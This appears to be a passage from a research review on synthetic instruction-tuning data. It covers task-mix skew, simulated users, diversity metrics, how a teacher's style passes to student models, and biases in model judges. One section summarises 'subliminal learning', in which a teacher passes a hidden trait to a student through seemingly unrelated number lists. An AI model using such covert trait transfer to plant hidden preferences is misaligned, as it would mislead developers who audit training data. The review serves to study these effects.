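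Generating more questions would not have added many categories. A random 165 of the generated questions covered 93% of the categories that the full set reached, so the rest mostly added new documents. The researchers made these questions to test a search system, not to train a model, and the students' questions came from a survey of 89 people. But developers also write training requests from documents, and they too can end up with requests about every page, whether or not anybody asks about it.

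### Wording, errors and follow-up turns

The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. A typical generated question was about which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student might just write "Timetable?". No single page answered 49% of the students' questions, because they were ambiguous or needed personal details or live data. By design, every generated question had an answer in the documents. A model trained on data with this gap would get little practice in asking what someone means or admitting that it cannot help.

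Most requests in the large open mixes are also clear. Djuhera and colleagues found that over 80% of the requests in both sets were rated "good" or "excellent" for clarity, and about 10% "poor" or "very poor". In single-turn examples, the unclear requests also tended to have worse answers, so filtering by quality would remove many of them and make the data less like real use.

The most detailed comparisons come from work on simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with at least four user turns on one task. Various models were given a summary of each conversation's task and pursued it as the user, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. For intents and feedback, the paper reports total variation distance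 on a scale from 0% (real and simulated users have the same mix) to 100% (no overlap).

| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Grammar-checker error rate | Distance in intents | Distance in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 418 | 2.1 | 28.3 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 2.0 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with a persona for the task | 2,102 | 6.5 | 14.9 | 27.3 |
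| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 90 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 6.7 |

The prompted models wrote far more than people did, praised the assistant more often and disclosed more about their supposed lives. Their requests also differed. In conversations about job applications, people mostly asked the chatbot to write or revise a document, while GPT-4o mini kept asking how to improve one. GPT-5.2 matched people's intents more closely, and its error rate was about right, though the errors may have been of different kinds. Giving GPT-5.2 a detailed persona tripled its word count and made it disclose even more. In persona-based data generation, details from the persona description probably end up in the requests in much the same way. UserLM did best on intents and feedback, but it had an advantage because its training data included WildChat.

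Other studies mostly agree about how simulated users write. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. The number of turns and the words per turn were similar. In *TRACER* (2026), judges who took simulated customers for machines cited a lack of human imperfections, such as typos and unfinished sentences, 94% to 99% of the time for the Gemini and Doubao models. Real customers also gave information gradually, while simulated ones tended to give it all at once, which makes the assistant's job easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), put people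 and models in nearly identical settings and found both similarities and significant differences.

Many generated datasets contain no follow-up turns. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) counts an average of 2.5 turns per conversation in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only one in Alpaca and Evol-Instruct. Developers can easily add turns. The generated set UltraChat averages 3.2 per conversation, and 70% of SmolTalk conversations have several turns, compared with 5% in Tülu 3. But the studies of simulated users show that the added turns may not resemble real ones.

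Language is another gap. Tülu 3 is 95% English and SmolTalk 99%, while OpenAI reports that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Liu and colleagues removed non-English conversations from their comparison, so it doesn't measure how well models imitate people who write in languages such as Hindi or Portuguese.

### How researchers measure diversity

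Many papers on generated data call the data diverse, but they measure different things.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and object counts | Variety in the main action | Questions, and differences of subject: all essays count as one task |
| ROUGE-L overlap | Variety in wording | The same task in new words |
| Lexical diversity | Variety in vocabulary | What the requests are for |
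| Distance between embeddings | Variety in meaning, as another model represents it | How often people make each request |
| Gini coefficient of category shares | How evenly requests fall across categories | Whether the large categories are the ones people use |
| Distance between category distributions | How far the task mix is from a log of real use | Differences inside a category |

Lexical diversity doesn't reliably distinguish requests written by people from those written by models. On the scale used in *From Real to Synthetic*, WildChat scores 86.6 and LMSYS-Chat-1M scores 59.9, though real users wrote both. Alpaca, which a model generated, scores 64.1. On a different scale used by Liu and colleagues, users simulated by GPT-5.2 scored 153 and real users scored 59. Developers who selected data for a rich vocabulary would get requests less like those people write to chatbots.

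An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Xu and colleagues plotted embeddings on a two-dimensional map and found that their requests surrounded those from Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. This suggests that their requests cover a wider range of topics, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances. A region of the map with ten requests can also look as well covered as one with ten thousand.

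The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when all categories are equally large, to 1, when everything is in one category. Kucia and Gawlik report 0.37 for the generated questions and 0.59 for the students'. The generated set was more diverse but less realistic, although a lower coefficient is often taken as better. The coefficient also ignores which categories are large. If people's requests were 70% advice, 20% writing and 10% code, a dataset with 10% advice, 20% writing and 70% code would have the same coefficient despite its very different mix.

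To detect this, developers need to compare category shares directly. If $p(t)$ is the share of task $t$ in use and $q(t)$ its share in the data, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t |p(t) - q(t)|$$

It comes to 0.6 in this example, so 60% of the dataset would have to move to another category to match use. Kucia and Gawlik used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.203 between the generated and student questions. Between the full generated set and random samples of 165 questions from it, the average was 0.016, so chance alone can't explain the gap. Both measures depend on the list of categories. Kucia and Gawlik drew up their list from the students' questions before labelling the generated ones, which avoids a list that makes the teacher model's questions look closer to the students' than they are.

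### What a skewed mix costs

Write $n$ for the number of training examples and $e_t(k)$ for the student's error rate on task $t$ after $k$ examples of that task. The expected error in use is

$$E = \sum_t p(t)\, e_t\big(n\,q(t)\big)$$

How often people ask for a task determines how much errors on it count, and how often the task appears in the training data determines how large those errors are. The mismatch matters most for tasks that people request often, that are rare in the data, and on which more examples would still improve the model.

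Suppose, as an invented example, that a dataset has 50,000 training examples and that one task makes up 20% of use but only 2% of the data. The student then trains on 1,000 examples of that task instead of 10,000. If the error rate on task $t$ after $k$ examples is $e_t(k) = k^{-0.3}$, the student fails on 12.6% of these requests instead of 6.3%. The other 9,000 examples go to the remaining tasks. If those tasks are treated as a single task on the same curve, their error rate falls only from 4.2% to 3.9%. Weighted by use, the overall error rate is 5.7% with the skewed mix and 4.6% with a mix that matches use.

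Matching use exactly is not quite optimal either. If $e_t(k) = a_t k^{-b}$, where a larger $a_t$ means a harder task, the overall error is lowest when

$$q(t) \propto \big(a_t\, p(t)\big)^{1/(1+b)}$$

Because the exponent is less than one, the best training mix is spread somewhat more evenly across tasks than users' requests are, and hard tasks should get a larger share of the training data than of requests. In the example, the task that makes up 20% of requests should get about 26% of the training data, though using 26% instead of 20% lowers the overall error by less than 0.02 percentage points. Tülu 3's large share of maths could therefore be sensible even if few users ask for maths.

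The formula treats each task as separate, but skills often transfer. To allow for this, replace $n\,q(t)$ with an effective number of examples,

$$k_t = n \sum_s w_{ts}\, q(s)$$

where $w_{ts}$ is the value of an example of task $s$ to a student learning task $t$, and $w_{tt} = 1$. If every other example is worth half as much as a direct one, the neglected task has the equivalent of 25,500 examples under the skewed mix and 30,000 under the matched one. Its error is then 4.8% instead of 4.5%, and the skew hardly matters.

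A skewed mix is also harmless for tasks that the student can already do well after pretraining or can learn from a few examples. Self-Instruct reports a similar pattern on its benchmark of language-processing tasks, where gains flattened after a few hundred instructions, but suggests this may have happened because the generated data was too unlike the benchmark for more of it to help. Training on general requests seems to help less with maths, because the extra reasoning examples helped Xu and colleagues' student models so much.

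### Does the skew harm the student?

In the cleanest experiment on transfer, Zhang, Wang and Charton (*Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, 2025) trained small models from scratch to apply rules such as "replace aa with bac" to strings of letters. They fixed the total at a million examples and varied the number of rules. Models that saw over 1,000 rules could apply new ones, but models that saw fewer than 300 could not, however many examples they had of each.

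The researchers then made some rules far more common than others. With 10,000 rules or more, accuracy on new rules hardly changed. With 1,000, accuracy fell sharply when the skew was steep enough to leave fewer than about 500 rules meaningfully represented. On this evidence, uneven shares do little harm once the data covers enough different tasks. But all the tasks in this experiment have the same structure, which makes transfer unusually easy, and real requests such as writing a condolence letter and debugging a spreadsheet have less in common.

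Comparing open mixes is a rougher test. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu 3 and on SmolTalk, which have quite different task shares, and the models averaged 50.3 and 51.4 over 14 benchmarks. The close scores also suggest that performance doesn't depend much on the task mix, but these benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and code, so they would not reveal a weakness in editing or advice.

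In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected synthetic data to reduce robustness but mostly did not find that effect. They studied a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often use a shortcut, answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. By that rule, "The nurse thanked the pilot" would imply "The pilot thanked the nurse". The researchers trained a Llama 2 7B model to generate new examples and used up to 73,080 of them to further train classifiers based on the same model. They then tested the classifiers on sentences designed to expose the shortcut.

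These overlapping pairs made up 3.9% of the generated examples labelled "follows", compared with 1.6% in the human data. But overlap was also about twice as common under the other labels, so it became only slightly more useful as a clue. The predicted pattern of better scores on ordinary examples and worse scores on the trick ones did not appear consistently, although in most settings human data did help more, or harm less, on the trick sentences. The researchers also built a deliberately skewed set in which every overlapping pair was labelled "follows", and after training on it, accuracy on the trick sentences fell toward zero. Skew can therefore do great damage, but the skew in this teacher's data was too mild to have that effect.

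The clearest sign of harm to real users comes from reinforcement learning rather than instruction tuning. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that differed only in the simulated user they conversed with, then had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with a prompted role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original model, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with a simulator built from WildChat users' messages won 58%.

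The researchers took all the simulated users' goals from real conversations, so the topics were realistic. The difference must therefore come from how the simulated users pursued those goals, including their wording, patience and follow-up questions. On WildBench, a test built from 1,024 real conversations, the gap between the two assistants was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, and was not significant in maths or coding. That fits the idea of transfer, because the correct answer to a maths problem is the same however tersely the user asks for it.

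### Correcting the task mix

Developers can take real user requests from a log and have a teacher model answer them. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a Llama 3 8B model trained on WildChat had a win rate of 14.6% against GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 8.5% with Evol-Instruct, 8.3% with UltraChat, and 22.0% with requests that Llama wrote from an empty user turn. WildChat may have scored lower than the Llama-written requests because older OpenAI models wrote its answers, but the result shows that realistic requests alone do not guarantee the best model. Developers also have to remove personal information and toxic content from logs.

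A small number of real requests can influence the content of a larger generated set. Suh and colleagues opened each simulated conversation with a real user's first message and had the role-playing model write the user's later messages. On WildBench, this raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 55% to 60%. The win rate was 61% when the role-playing model was given varied persona descriptions, and 68% when the simulated user was a model trained on real users' messages. With a larger model as the simulated user, the win rate rose to 75% if that model was trained on real messages but stayed at about 63% if it was role-playing, so a more capable model does not necessarily simulate users more realistically. WildBench and the training messages both come from WildChat, which probably favours the model trained on those messages, but the comparison with 283 people supports the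 same conclusion.

In *CodecLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a strong model reads sample requests from the intended use and reduces each to a use case and a list of skills, such as business planning and market research. It then writes new requests from these descriptions, so the generated mix follows the sample. The researchers report better results than Self-Instruct and WizardLM on four test sets with the same number of examples. They took the sample requests from the same collections as the test requests, so this is close to a best case for matching the mix. The method also selects examples on which the model being trained does much worse than the strong model, which may explain part of the gain.

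Sudalairaj and colleagues had people draw up a taxonomy of tasks, arranged as a tree, with one to three examples at the end of each branch. The teacher, an open model called Mixtral, then wrote new requests for one branch end at a time, so every task in the tree appears in the data. They trained Merlinite-7B on 1.2 million examples, and it scored 7.66 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a language model. Two other models built on the same base scored 7.34 and 6.84. Merlinite also scored higher than both on MMLU, with 64.9%.

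These results are weaker evidence for the taxonomy than they seem. The researchers did not test it alone. They also changed the training schedule, had the teacher grade its own examples and gave it documents to draw on. In addition, they used MMLU and MT-Bench to choose which version of the model to keep during training. A taxonomy only guarantees coverage of what its designers thought of, and unless they set the quotas from usage data, each task's share depends on how they divided the taxonomy into branches.

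Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, looked for pretraining text that the instruction data covered poorly. They placed both on a two-dimensional map of embeddings, estimated how densely the instruction data covered each point, and picked pretraining documents from the sparse regions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model turned these documents into requests and answers, which the researchers added to the original instruction data. Average scores rose by 3.8 points for OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia.

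Individual results varied widely around the averages. OLMo gained 12.9 points on the science test ARC, while Pythia lost 4.7 on it, and MAP-Neo lost 6.1 on the coding test HumanEval. A strong teacher model wrote the new answers, so part of the improvement may come from their quality. What people write about in documents also differs from what they ask a chatbot, and the questions from the Warsaw faculty's documents were spread far more evenly than the students' own. The method is therefore better suited to broadening a narrow dataset than to correcting one with the wrong proportions.

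Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a specialist model benefits from training on tasks outside its specialty. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, trained on 20,000 generated coding examples, averaged 64.2 on two coding tests and their stricter versions. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general requests from Alpaca raised the score to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 from 75,000 coding examples alone. Replacing 5,000 erased most of the gain, leaving the score at 64.5. Differences of about a point could easily be noise, since HumanEval, one of the tests, has only 164 problems. Still, the general requests were themselves generated and rather simple, so a developer can broaden a narrow dataset without new human writing.

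## How the teacher's style passes to the student and sways raters

A student model picks up its teacher's writing style more reliably than its teacher's knowledge or skill. This complicates any comparison of training data. The people and models that grade answers respond to length, headings and tone as well as content, so two students with similar knowledge can get very different scores.

### Why a student learns style quickly

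The training loss treats style and facts alike, but a stylistic habit recurs far more often than any one fact. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples and the teacher used bold text in 60% of its answers. The student then trains on 30,000 answers with bold text, while the date of a particular treaty may appear in three. If the developer updates the student after every 128 examples, about 77 examples in each batch push it toward bold text, and at most 3 of the 391 batches include that date.

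Style is also easier to predict. Every answer follows the same marker in the chat template, so the student can learn one rule about how to write after that marker. To learn the treaty's date, it has to connect that date with that treaty, and examples about other treaties hardly help. Once the student predicts the style well, the style tokens add little to the corrections, so it should learn most of the style early in training.

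A model's style is detectable even in very small samples. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model wrote an answer. With only 10 training samples, a classifier was right 40.3% of the time among four open models, compared with 25% for guessing. Classifiers given only the first token of each answer were right about half the time.

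The evidence about what students learn first is less direct. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a grading bias they partly traced to inherited style was strongest for the smallest students. They suggest that small models may be able to learn only recurring features, such as format, but they did not test this.

### The same requests answered by over 50 models

A fair comparison of teachers must give them all the same requests. *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) does this by having over 50 open models write new answers to the users' messages from WildChat. The models range from 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, and each wrote answers for more than a million conversations. Generating the collection took about 10,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

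The researchers then trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250,000 conversations from one teacher at a time. A model judge determined the AlpacaEval win rates in the table, which are corrected for length. Programs scored IFEval, the test of precise constraints, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0% | 37% | 30% |
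| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1% | 26% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 34% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 38% | 33% |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3% | 29% | 30% |
| Command R+ | 13.4% | 28% | 32% |

The choice of teacher affected how often the judge preferred the student's answers far more than it affected the student's knowledge. The highest win rate is three times the lowest, but the MMLU-Pro scores all lie within four points. Command R+, the largest teacher at 104 billion parameters, produced the student with the lowest win rate and the second-highest MMLU-Pro score.

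To find out whether students copy formatting, Feuer and Hegde counted its elements in answers to 80 turns from MT-Bench, the conversation test. These are some of the counts:

| Element | Llama 3.3 70B | Its student | Qwen2.5 72B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 406 | 331 | 741 | 808 |
| Bulleted lists | 116 | 109 | 230 | 260 |
| Numbered lists | 76 | 75 | 83 | 77 |
| Second-level headings | 38 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
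| Third-level headings | 22 | 32 | 135 | 149 |
| Paragraphs | 1,222 | 1,210 | 1,217 | 1,237 |

Across all ten measured features, including length, the ratio of student to teacher averages about 0.90 for Llama and 1.05 for Qwen (the paper's text swaps these two figures). The ratio between the two students averages 2.61.

These averages are a rough guide. The Llama student used fewer second-level headings than its teacher but more third-level ones, and these differences partly cancel out in the average. Much of the 2.61 comes from fourth-level headings, which the Qwen student used 33 times and the Llama student 3 times. A fairer summary divides the larger count by the smaller for each feature and averages these ratios on a logarithmic scale, leaving out second-level headings because the Qwen models never used them. By that measure, each student typically differs from its teacher by a factor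 of about 1.1, and the students differ from each other by a factor of 2.1, which supports the same conclusion. Both students started from the same base model, so the difference between them comes from the teachers' answers.

Strengths on benchmarks did not carry over so well. Feuer and Hegde compared the two teachers, and then their students, on the same six benchmarks. The better teacher had the better student on only three, as expected by chance. Six comparisons are very few, though. Even if the better teacher produced the better student 80% of the time, it would do so on three or fewer of six benchmarks about once in ten tries. More strikingly, the two teachers were essentially tied on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, but their students' win rates were 16 points apart.

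Feuer and Hegde also trained students on 500,000 conversations drawn equally from two teachers. Students trained on a mix of Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.36 over nine benchmarks, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for students trained on each teacher alone. Mixing two smaller teachers also gave a score between those from each teacher alone. Feuer and Hegde conclude that picking one good teacher is better than combining several.

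The win rates suggest that a student can acquire a style judges like even when only part of its data comes from a teacher with that style. The student trained on 500,000 conversations from Qwen had a win rate of 41.7%, and the one trained on 500,000 from Llama had 27.4%. The mixed student, which got only half its data from Qwen, reached 39.9%, well above the midpoint of 34.5%.

Teachers from the student's own model family seemed to help more. Qwen2 7B averaged 0.43 when it learned from its own tuned version and 0.39 from Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the tuned version with the much larger Qwen2.5 72B as the teacher raised the student's win rate from 27.1% to 36.7% but lowered its IFEval score from 40% to 34%.

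### Telling models apart by their text

Formatting is only part of what identifies a model. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 answers to the same requests from each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier on 10,000 from each model. It correctly identified the model behind 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then removed different kinds of information to find out what the classifier relied on:

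| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original answers | 97.1% |
| Formatting only, with placeholders for the text | 73.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Another model's paraphrase | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice identifies a model well even without word order or formatting. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But the translations kept none of the English words and were still easy to sort by model, so each model must also have habits in what it includes and how much it explains.

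Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues show how these habits pass to students. In one, they trained two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, one on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and the other on answers from Gemma 2 9B. A classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time. In the other, they trained two different base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. This reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In these experiments, the source of the answers affected the student's style far more than the choice of base model did. The differences in style may still be small, because a classifier can reach high accuracy from a slight but consistent clue.

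Working backwards from a student to an unknown teacher is harder. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on data from five possible teachers. Measuring how similar a student's text was to each teacher's gave results close to chance. Grammatical patterns worked better. A classifier trained on sequences of four word classes in the teachers' text, such as article, adjective, noun and verb, matched students to their teachers roughly 50% to 70% of the time, against 20% by chance. That is too unreliable to prove where a model's training data came from, but it shows that students inherit sentence structure as well as headings and stock phrases.

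### Sameness across models

If many developers use the same few teachers, their models should become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many models 100 open-ended requests and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between any two of the 25 models in their main analysis was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical social media mottos.

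These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. The pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study compared models with people answering the same requests.

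The two groups also disagree about how to describe the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two visible clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers they collected from newer models and in 90.2% of the original study's answers that they re-examined. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so the models can produce other ideas.

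Models can have recognisable styles and still produce similar ideas, so these results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. It is less clear whether generated data causes the similarity. Jiang and colleagues list it as one possible explanation, along with shared data pipelines, but tested neither. Training Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues made them much harder to tell apart, so training on generated data can make models more alike. Sun and colleagues also ran a classifier that had not been trained on Grok-2's output on Grok-2's answers, and it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's output would explain that, but so would similar human data or similar instructions to labellers.

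### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can even pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 as subliminal learning. In the usual set-up, described by Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, have it continue lists of numbers, discard any output containing anything else, and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. This works well only if teacher and student share a base model, probably because the signal depends on features of the teacher's internal activity specific to that model, as *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher's numbers led a Qwen student to name cats in 57%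 to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student in only a few percent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different origins, but it was usually far weaker than between models with a shared base. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's parameters instead of a small add-on, whereas Tang and colleagues still observed it. Ordinary instruction data can carry such a signal too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher with extra training in counting letters answered Alpaca's instructions. A student with the same base, trained on the answers, improved at counting letters from about 27% to 60% in one set-up, while a student with a different base gained nothing. The risk is therefore greatest for methods like Self-Instruct, in which a model learns from its own output.

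### How length and formatting sway judges

Model judges are sensitive to the features that students copy most faithfully. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose. In another 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call all of these ties. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer minus the share in which it chose the plain or shorter one.

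| Judge | Bias toward formatting | Bias toward length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. The order of the two answers, which had been a problem in earlier research, made almost no difference. The judges could also detect when extra length was useful, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time.

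Readers may simply find formatted answers easier to use. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the formatting pairs, and they preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by nearly 20 points either way, so the judge at 97% clearly favors formatting more than the two people did, but the judge at 73% may not. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

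Earlier research summarised in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that rich formatting and even fake references sway human raters as well as model judges, and that reward models favour longer answers. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model will tend to make answers longer, and teachers probably acquired some of their style this way. Sun and colleagues could identify tuned models from their formatting 77.7% of the time, but the untuned versions only 38.5% of the time (guessing would give 25%), so most of these habits appear after pretraining.

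Evaluators can correct a win rate for length. AlpacaEval's method, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and then asks what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,d)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $d$ measures how much longer the model's answer is than the comparison answer, $b$ is how strongly the judge favors longer answers, and $a$ is the model's advantage after removing the effect of length. The corrected win rate is $\sigma(a)$. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons with answers that are one unit longer, and $b$ is 0.4. Then $a$ is close to zero and the corrected win rate is about 50%, so almost all of the model's advantage came from length.

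Length-controlled win rates don't correct for headings, lists or tone. Feuer and Hegde used them, and their Qwen student still scored far above their Llama student. On MT-Bench, the Qwen student's answers were only 6% longer but contained 2.4 times as much bold text. Their content may also have been better, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a length correction can't separate the effects of style and content.

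Changing the judging procedure can help. Soumik had judges score the answers on five criteria and reason step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers in reverse order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from noise.

### Judges that favour their own students

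A model that grades a student trained on data it wrote may score the student higher for resembling it, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests, trained a student on each set of answers, and had the three models judge the students against one another.

Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. For two models $i$ and $j$, the leakage score measures how far each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' ratings:

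$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j)-A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

with $A_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(W(i,i)+W(i,j)\big)$ and $A_j$ defined in the same way. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score averaged 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger Qwen student showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini, so the effect is less general than its name implies. The score for GPT-4o and Llama may be near zero because the two models prefer similar answers. Each might then favour both students over one trained on human answers, which this score would not detect. The score is also not checked against correct answers, so it can show that two judges disagree,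 each in favour of its own student, but not which judge is mistaken.

The closer the relation between teacher and judge, the stronger the effect. These scores are for Mistral students with data from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between the teacher and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
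| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row is especially relevant to public datasets. Li and colleagues used one student's answers to train another student, and the original model, acting as judge, still favoured the second student almost as strongly. A developer could therefore face this bias without having used the judge's own answers. Mixing in human-written data reduced the score in proportion to its share, but no amount of generated data was small enough to rule out the bias.

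A teacher's answers seem to pass on its preferences much more effectively than its labels do. When the teacher only picked the better of two answers, and the student learned from those choices by DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. The score was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming.

Li and colleagues tested the role of style by having another model rewrite the students' answers before judging. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing stylistic features reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8% to 14.6% and 14.5%, respectively. Style therefore explains part of the bias, and the rest could come from habits of content, like those that survived translation in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. When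 asked directly, they did no better than guessing, though a small trained classifier sorted the three students' answers by student with 82.4% accuracy.

Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the judge's bias on real comparisons. Li and colleagues collected human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4, then measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3. Developers can also use a judge from an unrelated model family. This is especially important when they compare generated answers with human ones, because only the generated answers can have come from a model related to the judge.

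### When the judge notices the facts

A large difference in ability can outweigh a style that the judge likes. Feuer and Hegde had a judge compare their two students, each trained on 500,000 conversations, with each other and with the teachers on 80 MT-Bench turns. The Qwen student beat the Llama student on 40% of turns, lost on 22.5% and tied on the rest. But the Llama teacher, which used half as much bold text as the Qwen student, beat that student on 38.75% of turns and lost on 16.25%.

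On five turns, the Llama student lost to the Qwen student but the Llama teacher won. Feuer and Hegde read the judge's explanations and found that in four of the five, it cited factuality as a key reason for the Llama student's low score. The student wrote much like its teacher but got facts wrong. Researchers had found the same problem in 2023 when they trained small models to imitate ChatGPT. Five turns are a tiny sample, and a judge's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice. Still, the pattern fits Feuer and Hegde's broader conclusion that clarity, tone and comprehensiveness pass readily to a student, while world knowledge and mathematics pass only when developers choose data for that purpose.

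### When inherited style is wanted

Developers often choose a teacher for its style. A base model has no settled way of answering, so a teacher that explains things clearly and in a sensible order gives the student a useful style to copy. When another program has to read the output, the format must be consistent, and generated examples teach that cheaply.

Feuer and Hegde built their own training mix on this basis. It combines 246,750 conversations from Qwen2.5 72B, the teacher whose style the judge rated highest, with 99,800 multiple-choice questions for knowledge and 20,000 algebra problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on average after training on this mix than after training on Tülu 3's instruction-tuning set, which is about two and a half times as large.

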